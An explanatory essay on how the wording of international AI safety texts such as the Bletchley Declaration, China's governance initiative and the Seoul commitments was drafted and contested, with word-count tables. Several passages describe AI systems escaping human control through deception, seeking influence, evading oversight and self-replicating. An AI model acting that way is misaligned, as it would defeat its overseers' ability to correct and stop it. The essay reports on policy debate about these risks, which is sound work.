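# Who defines the risk vocabulary in international AI safety documents

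## The documents, the terms and how wording gets into a text

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, does not mention sovereignty. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced two weeks earlier, does, but it does not mention frontier AI, the summit's name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. Britain drafted the declaration and China the initiative, each in its own vocabulary. Ignorance of each other's concerns cannot explain the difference, because China attended the summit and is on the declaration's list of countries. The official English texts are the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

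Governments have issued a run of such texts since 2023. Most are declarations, joint texts that governments endorse and that have no binding legal force. Around them stand United Nations resolutions, Chinese policy initiatives and scientific reports that governments commission. The main ones, in order:

- October 2023: China's Global AI Governance Initiative
- November 2023: the Bletchley Declaration
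- March to September 2024: two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI and the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy
- May 2024: the statements of the AI Seoul Summit
- January 2025 and February 2026: the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report
- February 2025: the statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris
- May 2025: the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities
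- July 2025: China's Global AI Governance Action Plan
- February 2026: the New Delhi Declaration of the AI Impact Summit

Choosing words for a text like this means deciding how to frame the subject, including which problems to name, how to describe them and which to present as urgent. There is some evidence that such choices have effects, much of it collected in the literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. Krafft and colleagues found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions and policymakers by its likeness to human performance, which may lead policymakers to focus on future threats. The effects of a poor definition are easier to see in law. American export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, and officials had to update the figure six times in a decade. Courts cannot enforce a declaration, so any effect it has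 must come through attention and money, and those are harder to trace.

### From the host's draft to the list of signatories

The host government writes the first draft of a summit declaration and sends it to the governments it has invited. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, described Britain's draft for Bletchley, dated 16 October 2023, and a separate paper that set 25 October as the target for final wording, which gave the other governments nine days. The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) also included long extracts, but it relied on the copy Bloomberg had seen, so both reports come from the same leak.

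Even one leaked draft is useful, because a reader can compare it with the final text. The extracts that Milligan and Deutsch printed use the word "dangerous" four times, always of AI capabilities. The final declaration does not contain the word, because officials had replaced it with "significant" or some form of "harm". They had also cut a clause about AI systems that might "reduce human control". The comparison shows what changed and dates the changes to a period of about two weeks, but it does not show which government asked for them.

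Officials then comment on drafts in rounds. This stage is best documented for the European Union, because the European Commission needs its member states' permission before it endorses a text for the Union. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025) gives the sequence for the Paris summit. The Commission announced in November 2024 that it meant to take part, and the Council authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. The Commission then brought successive drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments. The register behind the Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People* (2025) lists one set, from Austria. The Commission submitted the final version on 4 February. The Council of the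 European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that by 6 February every delegation had voted in favour, and that Italy had added a note reserving its position on one initiative for lack of detail. The leaders met on 10 February, after their officials had finished the text.

Late drafting rounds can change very little. Transformer's *Leaked* printed the whole Paris draft of 30 January, and the passages on energy and jobs are word for word the same in the version that the Council of the European Union cleared. Even a slip in the English survives, "though the creation of network of Observatories", where the drafters must have meant "through". The New Delhi text also changed little in its late rounds. The phrase "while respecting national sovereignty" had been added by 10 February 2026, since it appears in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026),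 a revised draft sent to delegations that day. It appears again three days later in the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), where the list of endorsing countries still reads A, B, C. The final version from the Indian Ministry of External Affairs corrects the grammar of that sentence but keeps its substance.

Officials under a deadline rely on agreed language, which is wording that governments have accepted in an earlier text and can reuse without a new negotiation. The Paris draft has a paragraph of it, acknowledging the General Assembly's resolutions, the Global Digital Compact, the African Union's AI strategy and the work of the G7, the G20 and others. One of the oldest items in that paragraph is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, adopted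 in November 2021. A commentary on Bletchley published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites the Recommendation as proof that global agreement on AI was nothing new, although the United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021. Agreed language favours existing terms, because a diplomat who objects to a phrase that her own government accepted two years ago has to explain what changed, and a new term needs a government willing to argue for it.

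The United Nations has a more formal process for negotiating wording. Its guide, *Drafting Resolutions*, describes a committee going through a long text passage by passage. If delegates agree on a passage, it is provisionally settled, and a strong convention discourages anyone from reopening it. If they disagree, the chair puts square brackets around the disputed words and moves on. Later readings deal only with the bracketed words, until no brackets remain. Between rounds, the facilitator may circulate a compilation text that marks who wants what. In the guide's invented example, a resolution on chocolate, the EU and the G-77 (the developing countries' bloc) both want to delete the word "Swiss". A compilation text would be the best evidence of who supplied a term, but summit hosts do not normally publish theirs.

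Most of these negotiations aim at consensus, which *The Importance of Consensus at the UN*, by the campaign group C-Fam, defines as adoption with no objection and no need for a vote. Consensus can be passive, as under a silence procedure, where a text passes at a set hour unless somebody objects. In the UN Security Council, any member may break the silence or ask for more time. If consensus fails in the General Assembly, the sponsors can still put the text to a vote, which needs a simple majority, or two thirds on "important questions", according to the United Nations' *Action Phase* guide. Summits have no such fallback, and a government that dislikes the text can only stay off the list of endorsers.

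That threat has force when a host wants many signatories. Two of the most important guests at the Paris summit did not sign its declaration, as the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, repeats a report in the *Times* that Washington had wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. This is second-hand, but it fits the outcome, since the draft mentioned both the environment and the UN. Britain complained of too little "practical clarity" on global governance. A year later, India delayed its declaration by a day. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reports that the Indian IT minister claimed more than 70 signatories and hoped to pass 80. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes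 with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives the final count as 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China.

### Where the five concepts came from

Frontier AI is the newest of the five concepts. Diplomats had hardly used the term before Britain built the 2023 summit around it, while the other four had long been used elsewhere.

The term "fairness" came from research on bias, where it means that a system treats people equally, and researchers have given it measurable definitions. The best-known dispute dates from 2016, when reporters at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the program had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, against about 23 per cent of white ones. The company that sold it replied that a given score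 meant the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both claims were right, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved the same year that a score cannot in general satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. So when governments endorse "fairness" in a text without defining it, they leave open which of two incompatible standards they want.

Diplomats picked up the word "fairness" in May 2019, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. The five principles were inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Forty-two countries signed up, and in June the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Later documents reused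 the wording, as often happens with agreed language. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation has a principle headed "fairness and non-discrimination", and China's 2023 initiative uses the same pair of terms. The Bletchley Declaration lists "transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability", in nearly the OECD's order.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the "control problem" a standard phrase, and a research community grew up around alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Until 2023 the idea of losing control was discussed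 mostly within that community. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces the community back to mid-century control theory, and the rival "ethics" community to work on algorithmic bias and fairness.

The two groups disagreed publicly a few months before Bletchley. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. Researchers on bias and other present harms objected that it put speculative dangers ahead of real ones. Bristow and colleagues think the two-camp picture is a caricature, and they point to considerable common ground, including support for many of the same policies. They do identify one fairly basic disagreement, over how likely AI systems are to get out of control. They also note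 that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased police algorithm is not a safety matter for the people it singles out. The choice of label is a practical problem for a declaration, because its title and opening lines have to use one or the other.

Development rights have the longest diplomatic history. In December 1986 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development by 146 votes to one (the United States), with eight abstentions. It makes development a human right of every person and all peoples, and its preamble treats equal opportunity for development as owed to nations as well as to the individuals in them. The declaration also calls for international cooperation to give developing countries the means to develop. Applied to AI, this becomes the claim that every country is equally entitled to develop and use the technology, and to receive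 help in doing so. This help, usually described by the UN term "capacity-building", covers skills, computing power, data and institutions.

The word "sovereignty" came into AI policy from two sources, with different meanings. In a 2010 white paper the Chinese government placed the internet on Chinese territory under Chinese sovereignty, and in 2015 Xi Jinping put respect for "cyber sovereignty" first among his principles for governing the internet worldwide. The Chinese concern is outside interference. European politicians took up the word a few years later to mean something else. Ursula von der Leyen, campaigning in 2019 to lead the European Commission, wanted "technological sovereignty" in critical areas, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers of technology such as chips and cloud services. The more recent *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* combines both meanings. It calls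 for autonomy and for protecting Europe's sensitive data from "undue external interference", a phrase that would also fit in a Chinese text. When a declaration uses "sovereignty" without specifying what it applies to or what threatens it, each signatory can read its own meaning into the word.

Fairness and development rights are easily confused because both concern equality. Fairness is about equality between people. A hiring program is unfair if it marks down women, and an auditor can test for that within a single company. Development rights are about equality between countries in access to chips, models and trained staff, which no test of a single program could reveal. A system can be unbiased without being available to every country, or the reverse. Diplomatic English blurs the distinction. China's initiative calls for "fair" mechanisms of governance in its opening paragraphs, where it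 means fairness between states, and later for "fairness" in data collection and algorithm design, where it means fairness between people.

### Reading and counting the texts

Three questions, put to each text and each of the five concepts, separate a word that does some work from one that only decorates:

1. Is the term in the text, and how often?
2. Do the drafters define it, or only list it?
3. Does a commitment, a body or money go with it?

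The counts cover the official English text, without the title and the list of signatories, and include a word only where it has the relevant sense. This excludes "a new frontier of human development", a description of AI in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), because the phrase has nothing to do with frontier AI. The initiative itself calls AI "a new area of human development", and the two phrases are probably translations of the same Chinese one. English is a fair basis even for the Chinese initiative, because Beijing circulated it at the UN in English, with the same wording, under a cover letter by Zhang (2023), *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*.

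For the two texts of autumn 2023, each of roughly a thousand words, the rule gives these figures:

| Wording | Bletchley Declaration | China's initiative |
|---|---|---|
| "frontier" (of AI) | 8 | 0 |
| "control" (over AI systems) | 2 | 1 |
| "fairness" | 1 | 1 |
| "equal rights" | 0 | 2 |
| "sovereignty" | 0 | 2 |

Each text mentions fairness once, but they treat it differently. The Bletchley Declaration includes it, without a definition, in a list of ten matters that governments agree need attention. The Chinese text names kinds of discrimination to avoid (by ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender) and the stages of development at which discrimination can occur. Neither text assigns a body or any money to the issue.

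Whether a term commits anyone to anything depends on where it appears in a text as well as on the words around it. The UN's drafting guide separates preambular paragraphs, which give reasons and may be a little imprecise, from operative ones, which record what governments have decided. It also ranks verbs, with "urges" stronger than "calls upon" and "calls upon" stronger than "requests". UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from the UN's training institute, adds that a General Assembly resolution is only a recommendation to states but is a mandate for the UN's own staff. A mildly worded request for a report from the Secretary-General can therefore have more practical effect than a strongly worded sentence addressed to governments. Summit texts have no such conventions, so readers have to weigh the verbs case by case. The New Delhi drafters, for example,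 mostly "take note of" their new platforms and charters, which commits nobody to using them.

A text can express an idea even where the table shows a zero for the word. The Bletchley Declaration never uses "sovereignty", but it twice allows for policies that differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That wording protects a government's freedom to set its own policy, which is a large part of what a Chinese official would want from the word "sovereignty".

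## Bletchley, 2023: "frontier AI" and "issues of control"

The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "frontier" eight times but refers to sovereignty only in paraphrase. Britain had chosen "frontier" before it sent a draft to the other governments, and it used the word in a sense that was little more than three months old.

### An old phrase with a new meaning

In the two weeks before the summit, Brigitte Nerlich, a linguist who studies how people write about science, looked for the origin of "frontier AI". Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, had prompted her search by complaining that OpenAI coined the term and that ministers had let the AI industry set the summit's agenda. She published her findings in *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on her blog, Making Science Public.

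The phrase "frontier AI" is older than that. The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for it, only one for "frontier" as an adjective meaning cutting-edge, with a 1955 example about guided missiles. Nerlich found uses of the full phrase from about 2018 in a news database, and quite a few of the early ones were Chinese. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that Wan Gang, the science minister, planned to train experts for "frontier AI-related" problems. Nerlich also found nine results in a database of academic articles, the oldest a 2019 article by Chinese authors on AI in medicine. Most of these writers meant only that the research was new. *China Daily* publishes in English, so a translator may well have chosen the word, and Nerlich does not suggest that the phrase spread from Beijing to London. When a vice-minister from Wan's old ministry came to Bletchley five years later to discuss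 frontier AI, the hosts used the phrase in a different sense than the Chinese press had.

This sense of "frontier AI" dates from July 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, applied the term to highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) They gave four examples: helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model therefore qualified because it was, or might be, dangerous. They did not think any model then in use had reached that level, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. They avoided "general-purpose AI" because the European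 Union was using that term in its draft AI Act, and they conceded that their own definition was too imprecise to write into law.

Of the 24 authors, four listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language model developer Cohere. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. The first-named author, Markus Anderljung, was from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. Not all of them endorsed every claim, according to a note on the first page. OpenAI published the paper on its own website at the same time. Stilgoe was wrong about the phrase, but he had a point about its meaning, because people working for the leading developers had helped to define it.

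Three weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined "frontier" differently. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, the companies used it for large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, this definition excluded every model already on sale.

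In online discussions in 2023, people who wanted officials to worry about extreme risks also compared half a dozen terms by how each would sound to someone in government. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" reminded listeners of science fiction. "Advanced AI" was plain, but speakers always had to explain what counted as advanced. "Frontier" had good associations in Washington because of Kennedy's New Frontier and the Endless Frontier Act that senators had proposed more recently, although it made at least one person think of American expansion and colonialism. The companies had also adopted the word, so campaigners who used it might sound friendlier to them than they were. A more substantive worry was that a model some way behind the leaders could still be dangerous, and a policy aimed only at the frontier would miss it.

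The British government used two definitions of frontier AI within two months. In April 2023 it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. In September it renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce and explained the new name with a definition based on danger, which Nerlich matched to one on the website of Anderljung's institute. For the summit, the government used a definition based on capability instead. Its introduction for invitees and the public, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and said this built on definitions used by "civil society and corporate actors". The Government Office for Science (2023), in a paper for the same summit, called the summit definition "the government's chosen definition".

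The change let a government accept the definition without accepting any claim about how dangerous the models were. It also extended the definition to systems people were already using. *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper the UK government published on 25 October, gives the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the July paper, was among the experts who reviewed *Frontier AI*.

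### What the drafters attached to the word

In the text published by the UK government, the first of the eight uses is the definition, which follows the October wording closely but adds certain narrow AI systems that could cause harm. The July paper had left narrow systems out, on the ground that more targeted rules would suit them better. The second use is in a warning that frontier systems may amplify risks such as disinformation. Two more concern the companies, which have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of what they build and from which governments want more transparency. The other four are in passages where governments say they will cooperate more closely on the risks of frontier AI, follow an agenda for addressing them, support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and continue that research. Britain also won the other governments' support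 for a scientific report on the subject, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Fairness appears a paragraph before the definition, in a list of ten matters that need attention. Fortune (2023) took the list as a broad acknowledgement of many people's worries about AI's immediate effects. The drafters went slightly further than that, calling all ten "critically important" and affirming the urgency of addressing them. But in the next paragraph they called work on frontier risks "especially urgent", and they went on to say who would do what only for those risks. For the ten matters, the governments "welcome" what others are doing in existing forums.

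The hosts had planned this division of labour from the start. According to the introduction, the summit would concentrate on misuse (deliberate harmful use by a person or group) and loss of control. Misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation were "best addressed" elsewhere, and officials said work was under way at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. This is a reasonable way to avoid duplication if every country at the summit belongs to those bodies. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists nine countries at Bletchley that were in neither the G7, the OECD nor the Global Partnership: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Of these, only Ukraine was in the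 Council of Europe. The hosts had in effect moved bias to forums that excluded the other eight, although all eight had adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

British officials had given bias more room in their discussion paper a week earlier. Its section on "Bias, Fairness and Representational Harms" explains that deleting race and gender from the training data seldom helps, because a model can infer both from names, places and other details. The paper adds that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the system is behaving in a way its developers did not intend. If the Declaration had followed this reasoning, fairness would have been part of the frontier agenda. The Declaration does mention "alignment", but only in connection with control.

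### "Issues of control"

Britain's draft of 16 October and the final text both use the phrase "issues of control", but they explain it differently. In the extracts from the draft that Milligan and Deutsch published, these are issues "where AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text has "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and no longer describes an AI system acting on a motive. The negotiators also dropped the draft's ranking of misuse and control as the "most significant" frontier risks, and the final text says that "substantial risks may arise" from them. They kept the word "catastrophic", in a sentence about "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

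The discussion paper describes two ways in which people could lose control, one of them in almost the same words as the leaked draft, so "dilution" is too simple a description of the change. In the first, people hand decisions over to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, and later find it too expensive or too risky to take the decisions back. The paper compares this with climate change, where many people can see a problem coming and still find it hard to stop. As evidence that the process has begun, it cites two kinds of ordinary software, recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that have misdiagnosed American patients. In the second, which is the one in the leaked draft, a system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The paper judged that this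 capability was insufficient in 2023 and called the whole scenario "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

The leaked clause covered only the second way. The agreed wording covers both, so a minister who thought rogue machines were far-fetched could endorse it with the first in mind. That may be why officials changed it, though no published record of the negotiation gives a reason. The agreed text also uses the word "alignment", which is not in the published extracts of the draft. This was a gain for the researchers who had spent years on the problem. The word had hardly figured in diplomacy before, and now China, Saudi Arabia and the United States were all listed under a text that mentioned it, though only in passing and without a definition.

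The Declaration does not use the phrase "loss of control", but British officials used it in nearly everything else they wrote about the summit. It is the title of one of the sessions in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of notes agreed with the chairs of the first day's roundtables. It also appears in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), issued on the second day, and ministers used it a week later in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

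| Date (2023) | Text | Who had to agree to it | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Draft seen by Milligan and Deutsch | Britain | "issues of control", with AI systems seeking influence |
| 25 October | UK government discussion paper | Britain | "loss of control" |
| 31 October | UK government introduction (last update) | Britain | "loss of control risks" |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | "unintended issues of control" |
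| 1 November | UK government roundtable notes | Britain and the session chairs | "loss of control" |
| 2 November | UK government chair's summary | Britain | "loss of control" |
| 9 November | UK Parliament statement | Britain | "loss of control" |

The pattern suggests that British officials either met resistance to the phrase or expected to. They may well have expected it, because the published extracts of their own draft also omit the phrase. The European Commission is unlikely to have objected, since Milligan and Deutsch reported that it wanted any agreed approach to cover the risk of advanced systems escaping control, in line with its own legislation.

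Participants do not have to agree to a chair's summary, and Britain wrote this one partly to set out its own priorities. The summary says participants "recognised" that harms from misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were "particularly pressing". It does not limit this view to some participants, so it attributes to the whole gathering a stronger statement than the one the governments there had endorsed the day before. The notes of the session on loss of control, which Singapore's communications minister Josephine Teo chaired, are more cautious. According to the notes, current systems were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk, and it was unclear whether anyone could ever build one that substantially evaded oversight. But the group thought the evidence was too thin to rule out such a threat from future systems, and that restrictions, or even a pause in some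 aspects of development, might be suitable.

The chair was also freer to report disagreement, which the search for consensus had kept out of the Declaration along with more alarmed language. The summary records that participants held "a range of views" on which risks should come first. They also discussed equity, including the position of developing countries that lack the technology to build AI but will be affected by it. Some proposals went well beyond the Declaration, including that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer has proved it safe, and that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch.

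The idea stayed in British official use. A House of Lords Library briefing on loss of control quotes the October 2025 annual threat update by Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5. He spoke of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", which is close to the clause that officials had cut two years before. He added that he was not forecasting the plot of a Hollywood film.

### Extinction and equal rights

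Campaigners had wanted a much stronger word, "extinction". In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies and prominent researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a paper for the campaign group Control AI, asked the Bletchley governments to take up the point and set out criteria in advance for judging the summit. An "excellent" summit would agree on concrete limits to scaling up AI systems. An "adequate" one would acknowledge that continued frontier development put humanity at risk of extinction, and would accept in principle that governments must limit it. An "insufficient" one would endorse voluntary measures and let scaling continue.

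By that scale, Bletchley was insufficient. The governments acknowledged that catastrophe was possible, but the Declaration doesn't mention "extinction" or limit development, and it only encourages companies to be open about their plans. Miotti, by contrast, wanted to ban training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, about the size of ChatGPT by his estimate, except inside a single international laboratory.

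The published extracts of the British draft do not contain "extinction" either, so the British government probably left out the campaigners' word before any foreign government could object. Some sympathisers were still content. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about extreme risks write, a commenter under *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* welcomed the number and importance of the countries involved and hoped that stronger treaties would follow.

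Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the summit that all countries, large or small, had "equal rights to develop and use AI", as BusinessCloud reported. This was a plain claim to development rights, and it echoed the initiative China had announced two weeks before. Wu also used the hosts' vocabulary. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), he called for collaboration against the unintended harms of frontier models, and he sat in on the leaders' closed meetings on the second day, which nobody acknowledged publicly at the time.

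The phrase "equal rights" does not appear in the Declaration. The nearest equivalent is "inclusive", which occurs six times, in phrases such as inclusive growth, an inclusive network of researchers and an inclusive dialogue. The governments also "welcome" policies that could help developing countries build their capacity in AI. A country can object if it is denied a right, whereas its inclusion depends on others choosing to invite it. It is not on record whether Chinese officials proposed "equal rights" during the drafting or Wu saved the phrase for his speech. The chair's summary lists China's initiative alongside a South Korean proposal and the African Union's plans for an AI strategy, but does not describe what the initiative contains.

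Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others did announce funding for development, an £80 million programme called AI for Development that would work with institutions across Africa. The donors presented it as their own initiative, and the Declaration did not entitle anyone to the money.

### The quarrel over "frontier"

Critics objected to the word "frontier" on several grounds. The most specific objection came from Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who in July called it an "undefinable moving-target term" that excluded models already on the market from regulation. Infosecurity Magazine reported that others saw the term as a way for companies to delay rules on generative AI. Strait was right about the Frontier Model Forum's definition. The British definition partly answers his objection because it includes models that merely match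 today's best.

It is harder to show that the industry used the word "frontier" to escape regulation. Anderljung and colleagues argued that self-regulation would not be enough, and discussed licences for the most capable models and a supervisory authority with enforcement powers. A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to let its staff contribute to such a paper. It might do so if it expected licences to keep smaller competitors out, and the British discussion paper does warn that the cost of training already favours a few large firms.

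In *The harms of terminology* (2024), Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argued that people who see AI as an existential risk had promoted "frontier AI" to steer the conversation away from existing harms and towards future capabilities. She also objected to the colonial associations of "frontier". She dated the term's coinage to mid-2023, when it was defined, but according to Nerlich's evidence the phrase is older. The AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the power of technology companies, had long made the related argument that speculation about future systems distracts from what a few firms are already doing with present ones. Noel Sharkey, a retired professor of AI at Sheffield, whom Nerlich quotes, went further and denied that there was any evidence of an existential threat.

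Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, raised this objection in London on the summit's first day, asking whether it is not "existential for him" when a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan. At Bletchley Park, the notes of the session on AI and society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, also describe the societal risks of frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Most of the civil society groups that had come to London were not invited to the summit and met at the British Library instead, CSIS noted. This did not ease suspicions that corporate interests had captured the subject.

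The defenders reply that the most capable models raise problems that rules for other AI do not address, and Anderljung and colleagues name three. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and users sometimes discover a dangerous ability after release. Once a model is widely used, its developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, because people find ways around the safeguards. And if a developer publishes a model or a thief copies it, no regulator can recall it. Bias in a hiring program is easier to contain, because an employer who finds it can switch the program off. Anderljung and colleagues add that the risks of current systems also need urgent attention, and that rules for frontier models should complement that work.

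This is a good argument for separate rules, but it does not settle whether governments chose the right priorities. Attention at a two-day summit is limited, and the Declaration provides for a research network and a programme of work on frontier risks but neither on fairness. The hosts answered that other forums were already dealing with fairness, which was truer for Britain than for Kenya.

The reply also fits the July definition better than the one governments adopted. All three problems come from what a model can do, and a model that can help an amateur make a weapon is no safer once its competitors have overtaken it. Under the Declaration, whether such a model still counts as frontier AI depends on how one reads "today's most advanced models", which the drafters did not specify. If "today" means 1 November 2023, the category will take in more systems every year, and before long quite ordinary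 ones. If it means the current date, a dangerous model drops out of the category once newer models overtake it.

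## Seoul, 2024: risk thresholds written with AI companies

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments use the British definition of frontier AI without the word "today's", and cover general-purpose models that match or exceed "the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This most naturally means the most advanced models at the time. A closing note limits every commitment to frontier models, so on that reading a dangerous model is no longer covered once newer ones surpass it.

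The commitments also introduced the term "risk threshold" to summit diplomacy. A risk threshold is a level of danger, set in advance, at which a developer has promised to act. The governments at Seoul issued two main texts of their own, and only one uses the term.

### Who signed what

The leaders' text came first, on 21 May. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Bletchley had been a summit about safety, but the Seoul leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". They mentioned frontier AI in a single sentence, which notes the companies' commitments and changes the "particularly strong responsibility" that Bletchley had placed on developers to a "particular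 responsibility". An annex sets out the leaders' intention to build a network of safety institutes.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement that used the same three themes as headings. Nearly all of its text on severe risks is under the first heading.

The third text is a set of commitments made by companies, though the British and South Korean governments announced it. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, lists nine American signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). It also lists two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), two from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics), and one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu AI).

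China endorsed neither government text. Its absence from the leaders' list means little, because the leaders' session was small. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the summits as running on two tracks, a wide one that includes China and a narrow one for American allies. China's absence from the ministers' list matters more. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from that list, which also includes Mexico and New Zealand. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, write that China refrained from signing the leaders' declaration without ruling out future participation, and that it later signed in Paris. Beijing is unlikely to have liked the leaders' promise to protect "democratic values", but that phrase cannot explain its absence from the ministers' statement, which omits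 the phrase and which Saudi Arabia endorsed.

The Chinese government signed nothing at Seoul, so Zhipu's signature was the nearest thing to a Chinese endorsement. The UK government named the company in the first line of its list of examples. The signatories agreed to define their thresholds with input from their "home governments" where appropriate, which for Zhipu meant the Chinese government.

By the counting rule used for the 2023 texts, the three documents compare as follows:

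| Wording | Leaders' declaration and annex | Ministers' statement | Company commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "frontier" (of AI) | 2 | 13 | 12 |
| "threshold" | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| "severe" (of risks or threats) | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| "control" (over AI systems) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "human oversight" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "fairness" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "equal rights" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "sovereignty" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ministers dropped fairness, which Bletchley had at least listed. Instead of development rights, they offered capacity-building and the hope that countries would share the benefits of AI "equitably".

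### How a threshold works

A developer that adopts the method first names a capability that could cause great harm, such as helping people make biological weapons. It then sets the level at which the risk becomes severe and describes tests that would show whether a model has reached that level. Finally, it says what it will do if a model reaches it, which may mean tighter security, a restricted release or no release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these promises "if-then commitments".

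The *Responsible Scaling Policy* that Anthropic (2023) adopted in September, two months before Bletchley, shows how specific the method can be. One capability it covered was autonomous replication, meaning that a model could gather resources and keep copies of itself running without human help. The threshold was a 50 per cent overall success rate on a list of test tasks. If a model exceeded it, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the model, and would not release it until thorough expert testing had found no risk of catastrophe. The company promised to pause training if the safeguards were not ready in time.

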